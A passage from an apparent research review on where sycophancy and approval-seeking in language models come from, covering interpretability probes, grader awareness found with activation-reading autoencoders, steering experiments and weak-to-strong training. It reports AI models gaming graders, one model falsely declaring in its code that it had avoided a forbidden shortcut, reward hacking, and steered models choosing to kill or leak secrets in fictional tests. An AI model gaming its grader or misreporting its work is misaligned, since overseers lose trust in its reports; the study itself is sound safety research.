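Chen and colleagues repeated their tracing on the pretrained version of Llama-3.1-8B. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads and nine of the ten strongest answer-retrieving heads were the same in the pretrained and chat versions. The ten strongest opinion heads in the chat version had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads before fine-tuning. The answer-retrieving heads barely changed, at 0.118 and 0.117. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have strengthened a mechanism that already existed after pretraining.

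The pretrained model may not have been handling a user's opinion, though. It has no established convention for who "I" and "you" refer to, so the researchers replaced the user's statement with "The answer is (B)" in both the pretrained and chat versions. The shared heads carry an answer stated earlier in the text, whoever stated it.

Gupta and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for several families of models. Most of their pretrained models already followed cues in plain text but could barely answer questions in a chat format. Comparing pretrained and fine-tuned models in chat therefore makes fine-tuning look responsible for more sycophancy than it is. In plain text, the fine-tuned version followed wrong cues significantly less often than the pretrained one in four of six families. After fine-tuning on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no cues, pretrained Llama followed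 cues in chat as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. Teaching a model to take part in a conversation may therefore be enough to make it follow cues in chat as it already did in plain text.

Later training still matters. In 12 of 13 comparisons, cues had a stronger effect after the final stage of reinforcement learning than before it. That stage rewarded answers that could be checked for correctness, so raters' tastes can't be the direct cause of this increase. The stage just before it trained the models on pairs of answers in which one was preferred. Transplanting the attention patterns of six middle layers between the versions from before and after the final stage, in either direction, closed 61% to 73% of the gap in their susceptibility to users' suggested answers.

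Models may start giving in to bare pushback later in training than they start following a user's suggested answer. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier studies of both behaviors. One found that suggested answers begin to affect models within the first few billion tokens of pretraining. Another found that pretrained models rarely gave up a correct answer after a bare challenge, but that fine-tuned models did so. A bare challenge shows the model that the user is unhappy but gives it no answer to copy, so it is a better test of whether the model has a concept of what pleases people.

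The same study cites research that tracked directions for personas, including a sycophantic one, through the pretraining of two families of models. Directions from early in pretraining could still steer the fine-tuned models. This fits the claim by Marks and colleagues that pretraining supplies flattering characters as well as helpful ones. Steering shows that such a character is available to the fine-tuned model, but it doesn't show that ordinary sycophantic answers come from that character.

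### Experiments that are missing

None of the experiments described here identifies a representation of "this will please the user" and shows that sycophantic answers depend on it. Cheng and colleagues come closest, but their probes were trained on production chat models and don't distinguish what users want from what they would like to hear. Chen and colleagues traced the response to bare pushback to particular attention heads, but they studied only chat models, so it is unknown whether pretrained models contain those heads.

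Few studies follow the internal changes through training, either. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) notes that earlier studies of how sycophancy is represented each examined a single, fully trained model, and *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) states that researchers still don't understand well how the changes made by fine-tuning lead to sycophancy. Gupta and colleagues are a partial exception, but they worked mainly with multiple-choice questions, where pleasing the user and copying the user's answer look the same.

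A more direct experiment would use replies that please users without serving them, and replies that do the reverse. Researchers could train a separate probe for each property on a pretrained model and check whether the probes still work after fine-tuning. They could then remove the direction each probe found while the fine-tuned model answers users who have asked for frank criticism. If removing the direction for pleasing made the answers franker without changing how likely the model was to follow an irrelevant fact in the prompt, that would be evidence that the model had been acting on a concept of approval.

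## What a model represents about its grader

Researchers have come closer to this kind of experiment with a different proxy, the grader's approval. A model in reinforcement learning constantly receives scores from graders, usually without any description of them. Some models, including OpenAI's o3, speculate about graders in their written reasoning. Work at Anthropic in 2026 suggests that a model's activations can represent a grader even when the model doesn't mention one in anything it writes.

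### Turning activations into sentences

A probe detects only a concept that researchers thought to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that writes out what the activations contain without anyone choosing a concept first. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes the activations h from one token at one layer and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activations. Training rewards the verbalizer when the estimate is close, so its text has to carry information about the activations. The researchers measure success as

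share explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This formula doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The researchers therefore first train both parts on ordinary summaries written by another Claude model, and add a penalty that helps keep the text readable.

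One of their examples comes from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model. One task's instructions forbade a certain programming shortcut. The model used it anyway and added a line to its code declaring that it hadn't. Its visible output never mentioned a grader, but the verbalizer's descriptions did, and they treated the added line as a trick to mislead the grader.

The researchers also tested whether a representation of reward affects what a model does. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model always gave an odd number without the formula, but almost always gave an even one with it and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then took the description of the activations at the end of the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty", and ran the original and edited descriptions through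 the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activations at that token made it give odd numbers more often than adding a random direction did. So the model's answer depended on a representation of what earned reward. But this is an easy case, because the instructions stated the rule and the model didn't have to work out that a grader existed. The researchers also found that the behaviour was brittle.

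### False descriptions and missed ones

The verbalizer's descriptions often contain mistakes. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme of a text were right more often than claims about details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. They could check only claims about the text the model had read, because there is no known correct answer to compare with claims about what the model is thinking. The verbalizer also starts as a copy of the model, so it may itself associate certain tasks with grading and mention a grader that the activations barely represent.

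The researchers had no known correct answers to check against, so they used a related concept, evaluation awareness, which means representing the current situation as a test. They flagged a conversation if the description of any one of 50 randomly chosen tokens mentioned a test. Flags became rarer when they made test prompts more realistic or steered the model away from the concept, and more common when they steered it toward the concept. The method flagged two of 50 coding sessions from real use inside Anthropic, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treat this 4% as a rough noise floor.

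The method also misses suspicion that the model states openly. In one safety test, the autoencoder flagged suspicion of being tested less often than Opus 4.6 wrote about it, apparently because the 50 tokens usually came from outside the passage where it did so. The researchers recommend using the flags to compare situations rather than to measure absolute rates.

### Grader awareness in Claude Opus 4.8

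For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 4.8, the safety report released with the model in May, researchers ran an autoencoder on tens of thousands of episodes (single attempts at a training task) from across the model's reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 tokens from each episode, and a Claude-based classifier judged whether each of the autoencoder's descriptions reflected reasoning about a grader or marking scheme.

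In about 5% of the episodes, the descriptions showed such reasoning even though the prompt hadn't mentioned grading and the model hadn't written about it. A second classifier labelled 0.5% of all episodes "exploitative", meaning that the model was adapting its behaviour to game the grader instead of doing what the task intended. These include episodes whose prompts mentioned grading, and Anthropic thinks many of those could be fairly benign.

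The 5% figure is rough. Anthropic suspects it is too low, because 50 tokens are a small part of a long episode, but it could also be too high. Suppose one flagged token is enough to flag an episode, as in the tests for evaluation awareness. If the method wrongly flags one token in a thousand, and its errors are independent, it will flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%, of episodes in which the model has no such awareness. Anthropic writes that earlier experiments gave it some confidence that the awareness wasn't an artifact of the autoencoder, but that it doesn't trust the pipeline for precise rates.

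More direct evidence comes from versions of Opus 4.8 saved early in training, which sometimes wrote about graders unprompted. One had to add a post to a business's social media scheduler on a bare computer with one usable application. Nothing mentioned grading, but the model listed what the grader would probably check. Anthropic says such cases imply that the model then saw itself as prioritizing appearing to succeed over succeeding, but it found no clear examples of similar written reasoning in the final model. The 5% is an average over training, so we can't tell from it whether the underlying representation also faded or the model only stopped writing about it.

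### Coding tasks that other models grade

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, contains a more careful study. Fable and Mythos are the same model released with different safeguards. The researchers studied another version of it, which Anthropic warns differs from the final one in important ways. They focused on coding environments, which are sets of training tasks together with their scoring, and grouped them by how easily a model could exploit a grader that is itself a model.

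This time a second classifier read the flagged descriptions alongside the surrounding text and distinguished nominal awareness, in which the model represents only that a grader exists, from exploitative awareness, in which it considers how the grader will interpret its actions. Exploitative awareness occurred almost exclusively in the high-risk environments, where nominal awareness was also more common. Anthropic presents the shares in a chart, and a summary of the card by the company Digital Applied (2026) puts them at about 24% of episodes in the high-risk environments, with 6% exploitative. These second-hand figures aren't directly comparable with the 5% for Opus 4.8, which covered all kinds of training tasks.

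The difference between environments is more informative than either share, because if the autoencoder made errors at a constant rate, the share would be about the same everywhere. But the second classifier also received a summary of each environment, which could have influenced its verdicts.

The researchers therefore checked the result with probes that used neither the autoencoder nor the classifier. They recorded the model's activations at the end of the phrase "The Assistant is writing code:" and at the end of longer versions, such as one stating that another model would judge the code's style. The difference between the original phrase's activations and those of each longer version gave a direction for being graded. The researchers then measured how closely the activations at the same 50 tokens lined up with each direction. The activations lined up more closely in the high-risk environments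 than in the low-risk ones and, within the high-risk group, more closely in the episodes that the autoencoder method had flagged.

This makes it much less likely that the verbalizer's descriptions were invented. It doesn't validate the 24%, because the probes give relative strengths and have no natural cut-off. Anthropic also tried sparse autoencoders, which break activations into a fixed list of simpler features, but got no usable measure of grader awareness from them. It suspects that the concept is too complex for them, or that its method of interpreting the features was inadequate.

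Nominal and exploitative awareness both increased in the high-risk environments across successive versions of the model during training, and nominal awareness increased more. A separate monitor checked only the written reasoning, looking for references to guidelines that the task didn't contain. It also flagged more episodes as training continued, though far fewer than the autoencoder did.

### Steering away from the grader

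To find out whether the representation affects behaviour, Anthropic's researchers steered the model away from three grader directions built in the same way. As a control they used a direction from two sentences about a train arriving and leaving. They kept the steering weak enough that the quality of the output hardly suffered, and counted three habits in the text that the model addressed to users:

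- flagging minor decisions as judgement calls
- advertising its own good conduct
- declaring that it had followed the user's instructions

All three became less common. The model's reward for behaviour in those environments also fell, most of all with the direction that referred most specifically to exploiting another model's judgement of style. The content of the solutions hardly changed.

This is close to a direct demonstration of a proxy concept at work. Telling the user "I followed your instructions" takes no effort and wins approval from a grader that reads the report, whether or not it helps the user. When the researchers weakened the model's representation of the grader, the model made such statements less often and earned less reward. However, Anthropic describes the affected habits as mostly superficial, and saw no egregious rise in misaligned behaviour under steering. It didn't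 test whether steering toward grader awareness increases cheating.

The researchers also checked whether the representation is active outside training, and found little grader awareness in real coding sessions inside the company. They then rewrote some training prompts to look more like real use. This reduced the three habits and the reward, but grader awareness fell only modestly, so something else in the training prompts must also trigger the habits.

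### A script or a person

Anthropic's directions contrast being graded with not being graded, while *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* (September 2026) contrasts two kinds of grader in Qwen3.6-27B, an openly available model with 27 billion parameters. The researchers wrote 270 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contained the same task, but one stated that a script would verify the answer and the other that a human would evaluate it. The researchers averaged the difference in the model's activations just before it began to respond, then added or subtracted the resulting direction at one layer while the model worked on other tests.

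Steering toward the automated grader made the model more willing to kill or leak secrets in fictional workplace scenarios, and more inclined to seek power and kill in text adventure games, though less inclined to deceive. It also gave more answers it knew to be false on TruthfulQA, in some cases reasoning that the question looked like trivia, where a common misconception is often the expected answer. Steering toward the human grader mostly had the opposite effects. The model was much more likely to play fairly against a chess engine when it could have cheated, and when answer quality and score conflicted, it gave better answers and got lower scores. It also became more sycophantic on three benchmarks, though the researchers are less confident in that result.

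The two statements differ in both who grades and what is graded. A script usually checks whether an answer is correct, while a person may judge its overall quality. A reader who commented on the study separated these two factors using 48 tasks, then steered with each one alone. The table shows results at a steering strength of 0.3, with power-seeking scored from 0 to 100. The unsteered model scored 19.

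| Direction | Reward hacking, steering toward human or quality | Reward hacking, steering toward machine or correctness | Power-seeking, steering toward machine or correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 32 | 33 |
| Machine versus human only | 8 | 30 | 42 |
| Correctness versus quality only | 11 | 16 | 13 |
| Random | 17 | 14 | 24 |

The changes in reward hacking and personality came mainly from the contrast between machine and human. The evidence on harmful actions is much weaker, because at this strength even the random direction produced a rate of leaking secrets of 94% with one sign and 48% with the other. At a strength of 0.1, the original direction had a clearer effect on killing, with rates of 54% for one sign and 88% for the other, compared with 66% and 72% for the random direction.

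The same reader found that the study's direction had a cosine of 0.54 with a contrast between a program and a person archiving the answer without judging it. Its cosine with a contrast between "ruthless" and "ethical" instructions was 0.02, so the direction doesn't directly encode bad conduct. One side of the direction promoted words about computers, robots and automation, and the other promoted words including "thoughtful" and "warmly". When the researchers built a direction by contrasting human grading with no statement about grading, steering away from the human grader didn't increase harmful actions in the workplace scenarios. They take this to mean that the effect comes from the automated grader.

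One explanation is that the model infers what each grader would reward and acts accordingly. That could account for terse answers and for exploiting tests, but the researchers point out that no script would plausibly reward killing a fictional employee. They favour the view that the model behaves as a different character in settings that resemble automated training, and doubt that it reasons much about the grader. One reader suggested instead that a script implies there are no real stakes, so the model treats everything as a game. On either account, the model associates "automated grader" with things unrelated to scoring, so fine-tuning that strengthened this concept might change more than how a model handles tests. It is risky, though, to generalize from one direction in one fairly small model. A reader who objected to the idea of a distinct cheating character thought that smaller models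 might generalize through more extreme characters than larger ones.

### Pretraining or reinforcement learning

The concept of a grader almost certainly comes from pretraining, and the more general concept of approval probably does too. Anthropic's directions offer some support, because the researchers computed them from sentences that merely describe grading. Activations from training episodes aligned with these directions even when the model wasn't discussing grading, so whatever is active in training overlaps with what the model uses to understand English sentences about graders. Qwen's associations with scripts and people also seem to come from ordinary text, since they extend to a program that only stores answers.

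In another case, text clearly supplied a concept of a particular grader. The model in the "reward model sycophants" experiment had been trained on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study listing 52 biases of reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an autoencoder on this model using only generic text. Its descriptions of the model's activations mentioned reward-model bias, and sometimes the Oxford study, even for ordinary prompts. Later training had taught the model to act on 47 of the biases, but the idea that these were reward-model biases came from the documents. The autoencoder started as a copy of this model, though, so its descriptions might reflect what the copy had already learned from the documents rather than what was in the activations.

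Reinforcement learning affects when the concept becomes active. Grader awareness grew with training and was strongest where exploiting the grader earned the most reward, which pretraining alone wouldn't produce. This resembles the opinion heads in Llama, which existed before fine-tuning and had about twice the effect after it. But we can't tell from this growth whether reinforcement learning only made an existing representation active more often or also gave it new associations, such as one between scripts and ruthlessness. One reader of the Qwen study guessed that fine-tuning for good behaviour had linked the word "human" to honest and cooperative conduct. Qwen3.6-27B has been through both pretraining and fine-tuning, so the results can't distinguish that guess from an association in the pretraining text.

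The simplest test would be to repeat the Qwen experiment on a version of the model saved before fine-tuning. If steering toward the script already made its characters harsher in plain stories, the association would come from text. If the effect appeared only later, researchers could fine-tune two copies of the same pretrained model, rewarding one for careful conduct whenever a script grades it and the other for exploiting the script's gaps. If both copies still became more ruthless when steered toward "automated grader", the pretraining association would have persisted despite training that contradicted it. For the Claude models, the equivalent test would compute the grader directions at every saved stage of training and check whether they point the same way throughout while the activity along them rises.

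## Fine-tuning experiments whose training data fit both concepts

Probes and steering can't show which of two available concepts a model would rely on after fine-tuning. The most direct test is to fine-tune the model on data that fit both concepts equally well, then try it on cases where the concepts imply different behaviour. For the coding assistant, the training set would contain only programs that the rater judged correctly, and the test would use functions that ignore leap years. Because the training data favour neither concept, the test shows a preference the model had before fine-tuning.

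### A grammatical rule against a surface cue

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) ran this test on RoBERTa, an early language model, using simple English sentences that the model had to sort into two classes. In one task, every sentence in the positive class had a main verb ending in "-ing" and had "the" before "a". Sentences in the other class had neither property. A model could get every training label right by learning either the grammatical rule or the word-order cue. The researchers then reversed the cue in the test sentences, so that a model relying on word order would get them all wrong.

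The researchers paired four grammatical properties with five surface cues, such as sentence length, capitalization and the presence of the word "the", to make 20 tasks. They scored each model from 1 (always follows the grammatical rule) to −1 (always follows the surface cue). They also tested whether each model could learn each property from data where only that property marked the class. Most models could, but those pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on two of the grammatical properties, and the researchers dropped the combinations that failed.

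They pretrained twelve versions of RoBERTa on small amounts of data and compared them with the public version. They also repeated the fine-tuning with a few clarifying examples, in which the cue conflicted with the grammatical rule and the label followed the rule.

| Words of pretraining text | Preference with no clarifying examples | Share of clarifying examples at which the rule overtook the cue |
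|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Surface cue | Not fully even at 1% |
| 10 million | Surface cue | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Surface cue | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Surface cue | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion (public RoBERTa) | Grammatical rule overall, but often the cue | Already under way at 0% |

The small models mostly had the grammatical concepts but didn't use them. Learning to prefer those concepts took far more text than learning to represent them. This supports the hopeful side of the argument, because pretraining seems to supply a preference for the deeper concept as well as the concept itself. In one task, public RoBERTa needed only 10 clarifying examples in 10,000. Even when the word "the" marked the positive class perfectly, it usually used the grammatical property instead.

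The step from 1 billion to 30 billion words is less certain than the rest of the table because it depends on a single model, which was also trained on news and web pages, while the others were trained only on Wikipedia and self-published books. The results also varied a lot with the cue. The models rarely relied on sentence length, but they relied on capitalization much more than on grammar.

### How easily the model can detect each feature

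In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (2021), Lovering, Jha and colleagues tried to predict which of two features a model would use after fine-tuning. They started from a puzzling result with BERT, another early language model. After researchers fine-tuned it to decide whether one sentence implies another, it answered that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences share all their words. BERT used this shortcut even though 10% of the training examples with such an overlap contradicted it and probes could identify who had done what to whom from BERT's activations more than 90% of the time.

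The researchers' explanation combines two quantities. One is the evidence against the proxy, measured as the share of training examples in which the proxy feature appears without the intended one. The other is extractability, which is how easily the pretrained model can learn to detect a feature. They measured it by training the model to detect the feature on larger and larger blocks of examples, and counting the bits needed to correct its predictions about each next block. A feature that the model picks up after a few examples costs few bits. Dividing one cost by the other gives

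relative extractability = bits for the proxy / bits for the intended feature

so a value above 1 means that the intended feature is the easier one to detect.

The first experiment used a small network with no pretraining that classified sequences of ten numbers. The proxy was always the presence of the number 2. When the intended feature was the presence of the number 1, which was about as easy to detect as the proxy, one counterexample in 1,000 examples was enough to stop the network from relying on the proxy. When the intended feature was that the first and last numbers matched, which required about a thousand times as many bits as the proxy, the network kept relying on the proxy even when a large share of the examples contradicted it.

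They then fine-tuned language models on 20 grammar tasks and recorded the smallest share of counterexamples at which each model became almost perfect. The easier the intended feature was relative to the proxy, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation between relative ease and the share of counterexamples needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. When the intended feature was easier than the proxy, models used it without any counterexamples. When it was much harder, models could fail to use it at all, although BERT and T5 had no trouble learning any of the intended features on their own.

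Warstadt and colleagues show that pretraining can lead a model to generalize by the intended concept, and Lovering and colleagues show when it won't. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes similar findings in image models, some of which relied on a less predictive feature because its relationship to the labels was simpler. Lovering and colleagues point out that their result is a correlation, and that a causal test would involve changing how extractable a feature is before fine-tuning. Li, Wichers and colleagues came close to such a test when they used invented documents to control which values a model learned from identical fine-tuning, though they didn't measure extractability.

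Assistants are also trained with reinforcement learning, which uses a score instead of a correct label. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) repeated the test this way with GPT-2 in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. The model continued film reviews and was rewarded for positive text if the prompt had the intended feature and for negative text otherwise. In one task, the prompt began with a rating out of ten. The intended feature was a rating above six, and the proxy was the word "review" in front of the rating.

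Without counterexamples, GPT-2 earned more reward on the disputed prompts when the intended feature was easier to detect. In three tasks of increasing difficulty, it needed counterexamples in 1%, 5% and 50% of the training data before it stopped following the proxy. In the hardest task, when counterexamples were plentiful, it stopped distinguishing between prompts and always wrote negative text. Results were also mixed on prompts that had the intended feature without the proxy, which never appeared in training. GPT-2 is small, and the researchers discarded runs in which training failed on prompts that had neither feature, so the study is weaker evidence than the work on labels. It does suggest that reinforcement learning can also favor features that are easy to detect.

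### From word order to what a user wants

The experiments can predict only so much about intent and approval, because these concepts differ from the toy features. Whether a sentence contains the word "the" depends only on the sentence, while what a user wants or a rater will approve depends on a person whom the model has to infer from the text.

In the toy tasks the proxy is also shallow and the intended feature is deep, so the results can't show whether more pretraining favours deeper features or intended ones. Approval isn't shallow, because a model has to know a good deal about people to predict what a reviewer will overlook, and a larger model will presumably be better at that too. The RoBERTa results are therefore most reassuring about answers that merely look correct, where the proxy is something like tidy formatting. They are very weak evidence about whether intent or approval gains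 more from additional text.

The labels in these toy studies are also always correct, so an example where the two features disagree teaches the model the intended one. When a rater overlooks leap years, the label matches approval instead, and the example pushes the model toward approval, as in the earlier calculation in bits.

The finding that models can have a concept without using it seems likely to carry over to intent and approval, since it appeared in several models and under two kinds of training. So does the idea that the choice depends on how easily the model can detect one concept relative to the other, which means that a probe for the intended concept alone can't predict the outcome. Researchers could in principle measure the same ratio for intent and approval, but they would need many reliably labeled answers that a rater approves and the user doesn't want. Such answers are much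 harder to collect than sentences with a misplaced "the".

### Bad advice that spreads

More abstract concepts compete when researchers fine-tune a model on narrowly harmful data. A set of answers that all contain bad medical advice fits both the narrow concept "give bad medical advice" and the general concept "give harmful answers". Models often learn the general one, an effect called emergent misalignment. The best-known case is models trained to write insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites Soligo and colleagues (2026) as arguing that the general trait is easier to induce than the narrow one.

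In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for a model that fit the narrow data just as well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong example. If these studies are right, fine-tuning tends to use a broad concept that pretraining has made easy to learn, even when a narrower one would fit the data and nobody intended the broad one. That supports the claim that pretrained concepts shape fine-tuning, but it gives no reassurance that fine-tuning will use the intended concept.

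Li and colleagues dispute the idea of a single general trait. They fine-tuned chat models on insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports recommendations, in twelve combinations of model and dataset. Before fine-tuning, they averaged each model's activations on the training prompts and measured how far its activations on each of 822 prompts from a public chatbot site were from that average. After fine-tuning, another model scored how evil the answers were. The further a group of prompts was from the training data, the less evil the answers were, with an average rank correlation of −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

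Those figures come from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at whichever layer gave the best result, so individual prompts are less predictable than −0.73 suggests. For the three advice datasets, the prompts nearest to the training data were also the most open-ended, which leaves more room for an evil answer. The researchers could rule out open-endedness as the explanation only for the insecure code.

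Their other results are harder to explain away. Changing the format of the training data but not its content reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. For example, instead of training a model to say it liked out-of-tune recorder solos, they trained it to write a function that returned the same sentence. In the Olmo model, the misalignment directions learned from medical and financial advice were similar (a cosine of 0.77), but those learned from medical advice and insecure code had almost no similarity (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it behave worse.

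Li and colleagues conclude that the models don't switch to an evil character, the explanation Marks and colleagues would give for the insecure-code results. As evidence, they show that prompting a model to play an evil character produces no such relationship with distance. In both accounts, the outcome still depends on what the model represents before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues find that activations from both the purely pretrained and the chat versions can be used to predict how misaligned the answers to particular prompts will be, so at least part of this structure comes from pretraining.

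If approval-seeking spreads in the same way, a model that learns it on coding tasks would seek approval mainly on requests that resemble those tasks. That would be consistent with Anthropic's finding that grader awareness was common in certain coding environments and rare in real coding sessions. But giving misaligned answers is different from being aware of a grader, and nobody has measured whether approval-seeking weakens as requests become less like the training tasks.

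### Users who are always right

A few experiments from 2025 and 2026 come closer to setting intent against approval. They build on a design by Azarbal and colleagues (2025) in which a user asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and proposes an answer. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses a version in which the user's answer is always correct and the model always confirms it. For example, the user might say that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 6, and the model would agree.

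The users' answers in the training data are all correct, so every example fits two rules, "check the arithmetic and report the result" and "agree with the user". The models learn to confirm users' answers in general, including the wrong ones that users propose in the test. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) relies on the same side effect and separately measures how often the model finds the right answer when the user doesn't propose one. This helps to distinguish agreeing with the user from forgetting how to do arithmetic.

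This result is what we would expect if models favor the concept that is easier to extract. To agree, the model only has to notice that the user has given an answer, while checking 48 and 18 takes several steps of division. The result suggests that ambiguous data may not lead a model to the intended concept, particularly since these models could already do arithmetic. However, a model that follows the rule "agree with the user" might not be using a concept of pleasing anyone. It may have learned to treat an answer in the prompt as reliable, just as the attention heads studied by Gupta and colleagues respond to irrelevant cues as well as to users' opinions.

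*Inoculation Prompting* added instructions to the training prompts and removed them for the test. Most instructions stating that the user was correct made the model less likely to agree with wrong users later. With such an instruction in place, agreeing is the sensible response to the prompt, so training puts less pressure on the model to change how it treats users in general. Instructions merely to *say* that the user was correct worked poorly. Instructions to praise or gush over the user didn't reduce agreement with wrong answers, although they did reduce how much the trained model praised people.

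The instructions about praise didn't help with agreement, though one might expect them to if the model had learned to please users. This suggests that training taught the model something about the reliability of users' answers, and taught praise as a separate habit. The result also fits Vennemeyer and colleagues' finding that praise and agreement have different directions. The inference is tentative, because a badly chosen instruction can fail for many reasons.

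### A supervisor that makes mistakes

In the experiments described so far, all the training data are consistent with the intended concept, but real raters make mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) examined the effect of such mistakes in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by replacing the human rater with a small model.

They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, with its own errors included. They fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels. A third model, the same size as the student but trained on correct labels, showed how well the student could have done. The result is the share of the gap that the student closed:

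share recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor scores 70%, the student scores 80% and the best possible score is 90%, the student recovers half of the gap between the supervisor's score and the best possible score. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would also score 70% and recover none of the gap.

| Task | Share recovered by plain fine-tuning | What improved it |
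|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest gap in size |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size | Training a series of intermediate models, each labelling data for the next |
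| Predicting raters' preferences between chatbot replies | Roughly 10%, almost never above 20% | First training the student on the replies themselves, without the ratings, added about 10 to 20 points |

The students almost always did better than the supervisors whose labels they were trained to match. Burns and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, which they expect already gave the students good representations of the task, so the weak labels only need to elicit them. The experiment tests the hopeful argument, which held up quite well on the language benchmarks.

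The third task matters most here because developers perform it when they train a reward model, and it had the worst result. But its "correct" labels are human raters' preferences, so a student that recovered the whole gap would be an excellent predictor of approval. The 10% recovery therefore doesn't measure how easily a model finds the intended concept. It may even be mildly reassuring, since it suggests that a model trained on a noisy version of raters' preferences doesn't readily learn the real ones. The result is still discouraging for anyone who hopes to train good reward models from weak supervision. Burns and colleagues list the difference between this task and the language benchmarks as an open question.

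### When the student copies the mistakes

The students copied some of their supervisors' errors. A student that always answered correctly would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right. The real students often agreed noticeably more than that, which is possible only if they shared some of the supervisor's mistakes.

The student copied its supervisor more as training continued. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on correct labels often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 points more of the gap on the language benchmarks and about 5 on raters' preferences, but finding that moment requires the correct labels. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, plain fine-tuning should make the student imitate its supervisor perfectly. *The Capabilities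 and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory and advises against training the strong model too long on weak labels. Christiano had predicted the same about raters' errors two years before the OpenAI experiments.

Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. This is probably because a small model's errors are hard for a large one to predict. In initial experiments with different kinds of error, students generalized better when the supervisor's errors were harder to imitate, which supports this explanation.

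Fine-tuning the student on the supervisor's flawed labels also made the correct answers easier to recover from its activations. Linear probes trained with correct labels scored 72% on the pretrained student's activations. After the fine-tuning, new probes trained the same way scored 78%, noticeably higher than the student's own answers. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels reached 82%. So the student's activations had moved towards the intended concept, while its answers still reproduced some of the supervisor's mistakes.

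Much of the later work tries to explain why the student doesn't simply copy its teacher. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reviews a theory that the student improves on its teacher when it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes, and results showing that the gain grows with the mismatch between student and teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three other proposed explanations: the student has greater capacity, its training is more tightly constrained, or its training stops early. It then examines a simple case, in which student and teacher fit the same kind of linear model and the student trains to the end, to find out whether the student needs such an advantage.

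*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) focuses on whether the strong model already knows the answer before training on the weak labels. If it does, the labels need to do little more than direct it to that knowledge. Otherwise, they may teach it the supervisor's errors. This matches the earlier suggestion that pressure towards approval is greatest near the limit of a model's abilities.

In most of this research, the supervisors' mistakes are also easier to overcome than people's. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) observes that earlier studies generally assume clean data for the task, while in practice the teacher and the unlabeled examples often share systematic biases. Raters who prefer long or confident answers have a systematic bias, and more of their labels would only repeat it.

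Burns and colleagues identify a more basic problem, which is that their students had never learned to predict a small model's errors. Models pretrained on human text already have practice at predicting people, so a rater's errors should be much easier for a strong model to imitate than a small model's were, and larger students could do worse instead of better. If the students did so well because the small model's errors were hard to imitate, the experiment leaves out what makes approval a strong rival. The researchers suggest testing this by having children of about eight label data for the strongest models, to see whether the students still avoid copying their supervisors' mistakes.

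## Experiments with human raters and answers that only look correct

Other researchers have studied what models learn from the judgements of real people rather than those of a small model. Many started with sycophancy because the obvious explanation for it is that raters reward agreement and models learn to agree. That would be a clear case of models learning a proxy from ratings. But if models agree with users before anyone has rated their answers, the ratings may only preserve an existing tendency.

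### Agreement before any ratings

Perez and colleagues (2022) reported in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* that models agree with users even without reinforcement learning from human feedback. In one question, a user called Alice says she is a language researcher who is optimistic about her field, then asks whether most recent research on text generation is on the wrong track. The model chooses between "agree" and "disagree". Larger Anthropic models matched the user's view more often, while the amount of reinforcement learning from human feedback made little difference. Perez and colleagues thought this agreement might arise because people in online discussions often share each other's views.

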